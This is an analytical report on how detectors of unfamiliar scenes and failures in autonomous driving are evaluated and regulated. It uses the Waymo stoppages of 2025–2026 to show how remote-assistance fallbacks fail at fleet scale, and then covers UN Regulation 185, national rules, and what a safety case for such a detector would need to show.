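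The audit's data may also have contained few unfamiliar scenes. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 79.4% of the validation samples in nuScenes lie within 5 metres of a training sample, because the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly. When the researchers separated training and test locations, map-building networks did considerably worse, and some lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The same road can still look different on another day, with other traffic or weather. But testing in mostly familiar places gives a detector few chances to detect novelty, so VAD's near-chance novelty scores are weak evidence of how well detection would work in a new city or on a flooded street. Advani and colleagues also call for tests under larger shifts.

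Results from Wiederer and colleagues weaken this defence. Their regression network was trained only on dry days in Moscow, yet it ranked errors much better than the density model in the new cities and weather. The average remaining error was 0.272 metres with the regression network and 0.462 metres with the density model. What the network learned from ordinary failures therefore helped in at least some unfamiliar conditions. It might not help with an unfamiliar object, which the forecaster's map-like input could not show.

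An engineer can use both monitors. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot inspection system that sets conformal thresholds to separate success, known failure and out-of-distribution cases. A car could, for example, replan after a known kind of failure and slow down in a scene it can't classify. The engineer would still have to show that the novelty detector's extra alarms catch failures the other monitor misses.

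### The comparison that nobody has run

Advani and colleagues audited monitors on LaneSegNet, which maps the present road, and VAD, which produces a plan. Neither is a generative model of the future, so the audit didn't test whether sampling variance, ensemble disagreement or surprise would improve on the simple monitor, but its method could be used to do so.

The test would begin with one driving policy and a simple monitor that receives the car's state, the command and the planned path. Researchers would then add one signal at a time: the spread of Vista's futures, the disagreement between models, the error in a predicted image, or the output of a confidence probe such as C3's. The training data, test scenes and type of classifier would stay the same, so any improvement would come from the added signal. The baselines should also include a plan checker such as Argus.

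If computing surprise requires waiting half a second for the outcome, the simple monitor should also receive the car's state and new plan from the end of that half second. Otherwise surprise might perform better only because it uses more recent information.

The policy would have to drive in a simulator that responds to its actions, so that a failure means a crash or a dangerous approach rather than a difference from a human's path. The test should include places far from the training routes and kinds of hazard that no monitor saw during training. Researchers would report misses and false alarms separately for turns, straight roads and other situations, along with how many seconds of warning each signal gave. They would resample whole drives rather than single frames to judge whether a gain was real.

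Robotics research has come closer to such a comparison. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 34,000 parameters to detect failures using a robot world model with frozen weights. They compared the probe with 15 other monitors, including novelty scores and the variance between sampled actions, and the probe did best on the tasks used for training. Its AUROC was 0.857 on held-out runs of seven simulated tasks.

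Pei and colleagues also trained a probe on the features that enter the world model's predictor. This probe scored 0.831. Most of the information about failure was therefore already in the encoded scene and action, and the prediction step added less than three percentage points. If the same held for driving, a manufacturer would have to decide whether such a small gain justified running a generative model in every car.

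## The San Francisco robotaxi stoppages of December 2025 and July 2026

Every experiment so far has tested a monitor on one vehicle or robot at a time. A robotaxi company runs hundreds of cars in the same city, and many of them may meet the same unfamiliar scene within the hour. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road while waiting for remote staff to respond. On the evening of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic around a fireworks show. Waymo does not mention a generative future model or an unfamiliar-scene detector in its accounts of these events. But researchers often propose stopping to ask a person as a fallback for such a detector, and in December that fallback failed on a large scale.

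### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them.

The most detailed account comes from a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. In it, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can safely go, and it waits until someone answers. The filing gives these times:

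| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and hurries to park the cars or bring them back |
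| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The fallback therefore worked for about five hours. Waymo does not explain why requests surged at 5 PM. The sun sets around then in late December, so darkness may have contributed. The growing congestion may have contributed too.

Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published soon after the power cut, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. It had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo kept the procedure as its fleet grew, although it was suited to a small fleet.

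A Waymo spokesperson had also said that the power cut affected local connectivity, which delayed some confirmations, according to a statement quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The January filing attributes the slow answers to the number of requests and does not mention connectivity, so the backlog is the better-documented cause. If both contributed, the power cut increased the number of requests and also made it harder for answers to reach the cars.

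### How many cars stopped, and whom they blocked

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and that Waymo classified as needing outside help. Waymo had at first treated the number of stops as confidential. In its account of a city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars that were there.

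Some of these stops happened because of congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour rather than dark signals, and Waymo does not say how many cars were waiting for an answer. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more, someone had to retrieve the car.

Waymo and SFCTA give different accounts of how this affected emergency services. Waymo told the commission it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined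 to say how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot judge whether its staffing was reasonable.

### A queue with illustrative numbers

Suppose 600 cars share 30 remote staff, and each answer takes two minutes. These numbers are invented, not Waymo's. One person can answer 30 requests an hour, so the team can answer 900. On a normal day, each car might request help once every four hours, or about 150 requests an hour across the fleet. That keeps five people busy on average, so a car almost never has to wait.

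During a power cut, each car might instead make two requests for every hour it drives. The fleet would at first make 1,200 requests an hour, but the staff can answer only 900, so a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 450 cars are still driving, because they make 900 requests an hour. Of the 150 stopped cars, the staff are dealing with 30 and the other 120 are in the queue. Each car that joins the queue then waits eight minutes for its turn and two more for the answer.

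The next table repeats the calculation for other request rates. It ignores chance bunching of requests, which would make some waits longer.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars standing still | Minutes stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (normal) | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 2 |
| 2 | 150 | 10 |
| 4 | 375 | 25 |

When the rate rises by a third, from 1.5 to 2, the number of stationary cars rises fivefold. Stationary cars also cause congestion, which may trigger more help requests from other cars and bring the fleet closer to the conditions in the last row of the table. A queue like this could explain why Waymo's cars had no notable problems for hours and then long delays, but the filing contains no hourly request counts that would confirm it.

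Normal demand occupies five staff, so 30 would be generous if cars requested help independently, but they don't when one event affects the whole fleet. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

Any monitor that stops the car in unfamiliar scenes would have the same problem, and limiting its average false-alarm rate would not prevent it. Suppose each of the 600 cars makes one drive a day and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of drives. That could mean 30 cars stopping every day, or all 600 stopping on one day in 20. The average is the same, but the second pattern would disrupt traffic across the city. UNISafe's rule of stopping and asking for human help works only if a person is free to answer.

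Faster answers may not be enough once cars have lined up behind each other. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis in December, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) that the rest of the cars in a line "turn into paperweights" when the first one doesn't know what to do.

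### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told city leaders that in a regionwide outage the company can inform the whole fleet, so the cars don't need to contact remote assistance when they reach dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

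This should work better than hiring more staff. In the example, cutting requests by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 an hour, removes almost the entire queue. The alert also uses the fleet sensibly, because many cars sending the same request at once is good evidence that something unusual is happening. But one instruction now replaces hundreds of separate checks, so if it is wrong for a particular intersection, a car may proceed without anyone having looked at that intersection. The blackout setting also covers only one cause of simultaneous requests, and the next large stoppage had a different cause.

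### The evening of 4 July 2026

At 8:46 PM, about half an hour before the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, the city's transit agency warned of unprecedented crowds and traffic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter quoted by KQED that Waymo cars were already struggling with the traffic and pedestrians before the show began. By the end of the show, they were stopped in travel lanes and blocking key streets, and shuttles from the city's Muni transit service could not get out. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026).

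According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), Waymo attributed the July disruption to severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Waymo also said that some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled and had to wait for a tow truck. The reported statements do not mention a backlog of requests to remote staff, so it would be a guess to say that the December backlog had recurred.

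It is also unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. The Streetsblog SF opinion piece *Lack of good transit is the real culprit behind the July 4th* (2026) mainly blames poor public transport, though it also says that Waymo can't handle major events. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, but people can ask a human driver to move. On 4 July, people got out of their cars to shout at Waymos with nobody inside.

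Stopping also fails as a fallback when a car waits so long that its battery runs flat, as happened here, because the car remains an obstacle after the road ahead has cleared. An alarm would have been most useful before the cars entered the area, when they could still have taken another route or declined the trip. The city had announced the fireworks in advance, so a calendar and a map of likely crowds might have been a better safeguard than any model that predicts the next few seconds of video.

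### Cars that carried on when they should have stopped

On the same night, at least two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire. This is the opposite error, in which a car keeps driving when it should be cautious.

Four days later, on 8 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sent an open letter about such errors to developers of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had documented a clear pattern of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven directly into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond properly to such situations a "functional insufficiency". Morrison does not define the term, but in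 safety engineering it describes a system that works as designed but is still not good enough for the situation.

The letter does not name a company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference by end of* suggests that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the country. Morrison asked developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July and warned that the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers.

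Moving one alarm threshold can't correct both kinds of error, because cars that stop more readily for flares or smoke would also stop and request help more often on a night like 20 December. A car should also stop outside an emergency scene but not in the path of an ambulance, so it has to determine where it is relative to the emergency as well as detect that something is unusual.

Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". If he is right, developers should be able to collect enough examples to train and test their policies. An unfamiliar-scene detector might still catch some failures, but a car that regularly mishandles fire engines mainly needs a better driving policy.

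### The mayor's tests and what regulators did

Lurie sent his letter to California's transportation secretary in mid-July. He has little power over driverless cars even in his own city, because state agencies regulate them. His demand was "Prove it before you deploy it", as quoted by EVwire. According to News Anyway, he wants companies to demonstrate four abilities:

- clearing disabled vehicles quickly from active lanes
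- rerouting cars during emergencies
- sharing live operational data with local agencies
- withstanding major surges in traffic and demand, as shown by testing

The last test comes closest to the problem in the queue example, while the first would limit the harm once cars have stopped. A company could run part of the surge test without closing a street. It could scale up the requests of 20 December to match its current fleet, replay them to its remote staff, and measure how long each simulated car waits.

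Waymo replied that it shares the city's goal of safe and accessible transport and has successfully supported other major events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and FIFA World Cup games. Those successes show that its cars can cope with some large crowds, but not with an unplanned event across the whole city. Crash statistics don't show that either. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in the newspaper's own analysis that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but that rate doesn't include cars that delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

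Some new rules address the period after a car has stopped. Since 1 July, California has required companies to have staff answer a dedicated hotline within 30 seconds, provide two-way communication in each car and keep cars out of areas that first responders mark on a map, which is called emergency geofencing. Congressman Kevin Mullin has proposed similar federal rules that would require companies to comply with a geofence request within two minutes, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). A 30-second limit is a large improvement on 53 minutes, but companies still have to meet it when many people call at once.

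Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulation to extend to how companies use remote assistance, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. But Waymo told the utilities commission that the December event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking to address.

On 14 August, the commission's staff allowed Waymo to expand its service in Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, citing the December power cut. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, rejected the protest because staff could consider only the company's passenger safety plan, while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for safe driving. But the DMV had approved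 the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut. Staff did ask Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and received its answer on 15 May, seven weeks before the fireworks.

The strictest measure so far concerns cars that kept driving rather than stopping. On 11 November, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two recent incidents, one in which three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 and another in which a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and temporarily restricted freeway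 driving in its other markets too. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. It will keep the ban until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

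## The United Nations regulation on automated driving of June 2026

A United Nations regulation would make manufacturers present their evidence before they sell a car, whereas California's DMV demanded evidence about construction zones after Waymo's cars had driven into them. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva that writes vehicle rules for many countries, adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel text for countries with other legal systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the two texts as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

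### Two texts with different legal force

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, so when an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle, the other countries that apply the Regulation accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its national rules, or explain in writing why it can't.

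| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect on a manufacturer | An authority approves the vehicle type before sale | None until a country writes it into national rules |
| Effect on other countries | Those applying it accept the approval | Each keeps its own system |
| Examples of members | EU countries, Britain, Japan, Norway, Australia | United States, China, Canada, and many 1958 members |
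| Start | About 30 January 2027 | Established by the vote, with national dates to follow |

UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, while CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 Agreement six months to object. If no more than one-fifth object, Regulation No. 185 is considered adopted and enters into force the same day. A country can still decline to apply it.

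Even after a vehicle is approved, national traffic law determines whether it may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and on which roads.

### What the rules require when a scene is unfamiliar

An automated driving system must not create unreasonable risks and must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single clear-cut measure of performance. Japan's representative told the Forum in March that the two texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. The safety management system is the company's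 procedures for finding and controlling risks, and the safety case is a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. It has no separate category for unfamiliar scenes. A rare traffic sign would presumably be a nominal situation, a mattress falling off a lorry a critical one, and mud on the lens a failure. The manufacturer therefore has to deal with unfamiliar scenes under all three headings, and a single monitor for them would contribute to each.

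The car must also handle the limits of its operational design domain safely. The annexes list foreseeable hazards in some detail, including animal behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that in May the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of road users, and that some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. An unfamiliar-scene detector is most needed for the scenes that any such list leaves out because nobody thought of them.

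AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish features that need a person who can take over when asked from features that do not. As a fallback when nobody takes over, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which will often mean stopping. A British discussion paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives collisions, faults, remote termination, departure from the operational design domain and a failed handover as examples of reasons for doing so. These examples do not include high uncertainty inside the domain. A manufacturer could add that as a reason, but would then have to defend its choice of threshold.

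A car that stops too readily may break another requirement, that the system avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that slowing for traffic lights or waiting at an unprotected turn is normal, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. The summary by GlobalAutoRegs mentions no time limit, so it would be arguable whether the two-minute stops in San Francisco were unreasonable.

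The most obvious gap is remote assistance, which Waymo's cars were waiting for in December 2025. The working group that drafted the rules listed it among the items that the original versions don't address. In October 2026 Britain suggested that the group might develop requirements for how a car performs "when expected remote support is not provided", in the words of GlobalAutoRegs' summary. Until such requirements exist, an assessor can ask what happens if 600 cars call 30 remote staff at once, but only under the general duties to be safe and not to disrupt traffic.

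### What the documents contain on machine learning

CLEPA calls the framework "strictly technology-neutral". The Regulation thus applies to learned driving policies and hand-written rules alike. GlobalAutoRegs doesn't list uncertainty estimates or out-of-distribution detection among the contents of the Global Technical Regulation (*ADS*, 2026) or among the topics of the guidance document of November 2026. On this evidence, a manufacturer may install an uncertainty monitor but doesn't have to, and an assessor has no specific instructions for judging one.

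The Forum's experts have at least received research on the subject, though it creates no duties for manufacturers. In March 2026 China submitted several papers to their discussions on artificial intelligence, including one on uncertainty in object detection and another on managing uncertainty from prediction to planning, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

Japan raised learned policies directly in October, more than three months after the vote, in a paper on end-to-end systems, where one model performs the whole task from perception to decision. Japan sees benefits in these systems, such as flexible responses and less need for detailed maps. But it worries that assessors can't see how the model decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues first,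 then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

Another expert document, according to GlobalAutoRegs, describes regulated safety systems as ones that do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new validation and assessment before the manufacturer sends it to cars. AdaRIP, which updates its models during a drive, would not fit that description. The Netherlands has since proposed a management system for artificial intelligence that would cover data, model development and changes, so that model updates would not need re-approval. This would be convenient for a company that retrains every month, but the authority would depend more on the company's own checks, and even a small retraining can invalidate a monitor's threshold.

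### One approval, from application to reporting

Suppose a company applies to a European authority in 2027 for approval of a driverless taxi. The taxi has a learned policy and a monitor that measures disagreement between five generative models of the future. Its operational design domain is a set of city streets at up to 50 km/h, in any weather except snow. The taxi slows down when disagreement is high and pulls over if disagreement stays high.

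The authority begins with the company's safety management system. Under proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it would verify that the safety policy covers principles and objectives, the risks of the technology, the structure of the organisation, evidence of commitment, and ways to engage staff in a culture of safety. An assessor can confirm that these documents exist, but has to judge whether the company would listen to an engineer who wanted to delay a release.

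Next, in the safety case, the company claims to have covered the situations the taxi can reasonably be expected to meet. A European Commission proposal of April 2026 would let an assessor evaluate coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rules, along with the links between them. Under the proposal, no single one of these is enough. If each of the four lists had 20 entries, 20 well-chosen tests could include every entry once, but there would be 160,000 possible combinations. Most would be harmless or impossible. The assessor has to decide which of the rest matter, and the company may have missed an ordinary hazard in an unusual combination.

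The company also has to show that its test environments, including its simulator, are credible. If it used a generative world model to create strange scenes, realistic images would not be enough, because a monitor built from similar models might predict generated video more accurately than real video. The monitor might then miss hazards or raise alarms for reasons unrelated to them. The assessor would want at least a sample of the scenes repeated on a test track, and would have to decide how closely the alarm scores from the track and the simulator need to match.

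Tests of the fallback must be "sufficient". In its proposed explanation, the Commission asks the manufacturer to justify its choice and number of scenarios, and drops earlier references to statistical methods for sample size. Suppose the taxi pulls over safely in all 40 of its tests. If the tests were independent and representative, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 tests without a failure. Under the proposal, the assessor could accept either number of tests.

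The authority can then run its own tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. These tests are the best opportunity to examine the monitor, because the assessor can choose an object that the company has never seen. Suppose the taxi meets an overturned trailer and brakes in time, but the monitor's score hardly changes. If the safety case relies on the monitor to detect trailers, the assessor should reject that part of the argument, even though the taxi passed the test.

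If the taxi had hit the trailer, the company would have to give the authority a root-cause analysis, under guidance proposed by the engineering association SAE. It would also have to show that it had addressed any cause involving the system. With five networks that all missed the trailer, the company might be able to do no more than report that the training data lacked overturned trailers, add some, and test again.

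The company must also compare the taxi with a competent and careful human driver. The proposed guidance treats this driver as a general concept and does not presume that any method of comparison is better than another. Suppose all drivers in the city average two injury crashes per million kilometres, sober and attentive ones average one, and the taxi is expected to have 1.5. The taxi would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one. The Regulation's wording favours comparison with the careful driver, but the company may prefer a different reference group or compare behaviour instead of crashes, and the assessor has to decide whether its choice is fair.

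Once the taxi is in service, the draft described by Consumer Reports requires the company to give prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The car must also have a data storage system. Under the proposed guidance, its data should be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. The record would be far more useful to investigators if it included the monitor's score, the threshold and the software version, since otherwise nobody could tell a missed hazard from an alarm that came too late.

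Suppose that 60 taxis pull over within an hour on the first foggy morning, without a collision. SAE's proposed guidance would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the declared domain made it one. Fog is inside this taxi's domain, and 60 stops are frequent, but their severity depends on where the taxis stopped and whom they blocked. The company might call the event a success for its monitor, but a fire chief might disagree if the taxis blocked fire engines.

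The Commission has also presented measures that could reveal such trends earlier by counting near misses as well as crashes. On recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. That distance is small just before many crashes, so the result may be weak evidence that it gives early warning. It is still an easy baseline to compute, and an assessor could reasonably ask the company whether its five models of the future perform better.

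### The case for judgement and the case against it

CLEPA argues that an outcome-based framework like this one gives a clear path to many technologies, from perception systems to validation tools. A detailed test for today's monitors could soon be out of date. If the Forum had required ensemble disagreement in 2020, when Robust Imitative Planning looked promising, manufacturers might now have to use a signal that later studies cast doubt on. A fixed list of test scenes would also encourage companies to train for those scenes, which would then no longer be unfamiliar. Allowing assessors to ask for surprise tests avoids both problems.

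However, two competent assessors may reach different results from the same evidence. This is more serious because countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be easiest to satisfy. A country may also admit a car based on an examination that its own experts could not have carried out. When Switzerland asked in January whether authorities that receive an approval from abroad must have the required competencies, Britain's representative answered that only the authority that grants the approval must have them.

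Some of the uncertainty comes from the Regulation's text. A British paper of September 2026 found requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The guidance document is meant to make authorities more consistent, but it cannot create new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for possible adoption of the guidance in March 2027, after the Regulation is due to take effect.

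Britain and its vehicle approval agency have begun to examine whether suppliers could obtain approval for the driving system alone. One independent audit could then serve several makes of car, which would suit a company that sells a learned policy to many manufacturers. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it might be unclear who is legally responsible for a failure. The supplier would also have calibrated its monitor with cameras in one arrangement, and another car might mount them higher or further apart.

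Some of these problems can shrink with experience. The Forum's experts have set up workshops on applying the rules and a task force for exchanging information about scenarios, so that a hazard found in one country could become a test in another. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules should be seen as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right for uncertainty monitors in particular, because the Regulation lets an assessor ask good questions about them but does not yet provide an agreed way to judge the answers.

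### Self-certification in the United States

No American authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and enforce once the cars are on the road. Consumer Reports warned the agency in February that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under this system, and asked for independent assessment. A company could write the same safety case for both markets, but in the United States nobody outside the company would have to test the monitor on an overturned trailer.

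Most federal standards concern the vehicle rather than how well it drives, and many assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* on a separate research project describes an evaluation of how 81 of these standards apply to unconventional designs, particularly those with automated driving systems. A manufacturer whose design doesn't fit a standard can request an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in July 2026 for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Such an exemption determines which vehicle standards apply, not whether the software can cope with a flooded street. Consumer Reports wants exemptions to be limited, based on evidence and open to public scrutiny.

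Consumer Reports also complains about missing data, which matters just as much for judging a monitor. NHTSA already requires reports of certain crashes, but Consumer Reports points out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Ten crashes in 1 million miles is 50 times the rate of ten crashes in 50 million. It also wants each report to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether it had begun its fallback, and whether remote staff were involved. With those details and the mileage, outsiders could begin to estimate how often a fallback came too late. They still couldn't count unnecessary stops that end without a crash unless companies had to report those too.

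The Global Technical Regulation might influence the planned US national standard for automated driving. NHTSA asked for comments on how the US position on the draft could relate to future domestic action. For now it is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders (the subject of Morrison's letter in July). A final version is unlikely before the comment period ends on 31 July 2027.

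### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). In March 2026 the Commission added technical specifications for automated valet parking (European Commission, 2026). Inside Global Tech (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026) expects the Union to bring the UN Regulation into its approval system soon after adoption. Manufacturers would then need approval under the UN Regulation to sell cars that take over the whole driving task, including those that still need a person ready to step in.

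Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles, which must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a named company responsible for how an authorised car drives. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. British assessors, like their UN counterparts, will have to decide which human driver to use for comparison.

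China's representative told the Forum's experts in January that the country's national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions. The resulting mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers automated cars whether or not they need a person ready to take over.

If that person fails to respond, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to pull over. These instructions are much easier to test than a duty to avoid unreasonable disruption. They also make false alarms more serious, because after such a stop the system can't be switched on again until someone restarts the vehicle. An uncertainty monitor that triggers this manoeuvre would therefore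 need a higher threshold than one that only slows the car, and would miss more unfamiliar scenes.

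## What a safety case would have to show about an unfamiliar-scene detector

The UN Regulation requires a safety case, but the manufacturer has to work out what it should contain about an unfamiliar-scene detector. The driverless taxi in the approval example has a detector that measures disagreement between five generative models. If the company wants to cite this detector as a reason to allow the taxi on the road, its top claim must state a level of risk, because no test could refute a claim that the detector "improves safety". For example, the company could claim that unfamiliar scenes will lead to no more than two collisions per million kilometres, including any that the fallback causes.

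The numbers in this example are illustrative. A scene is 100 metres of driving, or ten seconds at 36 km/h. One scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, so the taxi meets 1,000 unfamiliar scenes per million kilometres. Without a detector, the policy would crash in 1% of them, or ten times per million kilometres.

Five claims support the top one: the detector catches the scenes that matter, it raises the alarm early enough, its false alarms are tolerable, its failures are independent enough of the policy's, and the fallback is safer than continuing. The table shows one way to divide up the two permitted collisions.

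| How a collision still happens | Assumption | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the scene | It misses 5%, independently of the policy's failures | 0.50 |
| The alarm comes too late, or the fallback doesn't avoid the hazard | This happens in a tenth of the 9.5 would-be crashes that the detector flags | 0.95 |
| Another vehicle hits the taxi as it brakes | 2,000 alarms, with one such collision per 4,000 | 0.50 |
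| Total | | 1.95 |

The total leaves almost no margin, so the top claim fails if any of these assumptions is much too optimistic.

### What three standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken camera. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a working sensor that can't detect an obstacle in certain light, which falls under ISO 21448. Most hazards from unfamiliar scenes do too, because the policy runs as its developers built it and still plans a bad path.

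*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. The company has to test the dangerous scenarios it knows about and search for those it doesn't. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps, in which the company decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses tests that can show whether the car meets that limit, and monitors cars in service to check its estimate of the risk. The standard doesn't fix a confidence level, so an assessor should ask why the company chose the one it used.

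ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends these rules to artificial intelligence. It applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI used "as a safety mechanism", so it would cover a learned detector as well as the policy. ISO considers the range of uses too wide for detailed requirements, so it expects each project to make its own safety argument. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), work on that argument continues throughout the system's life.

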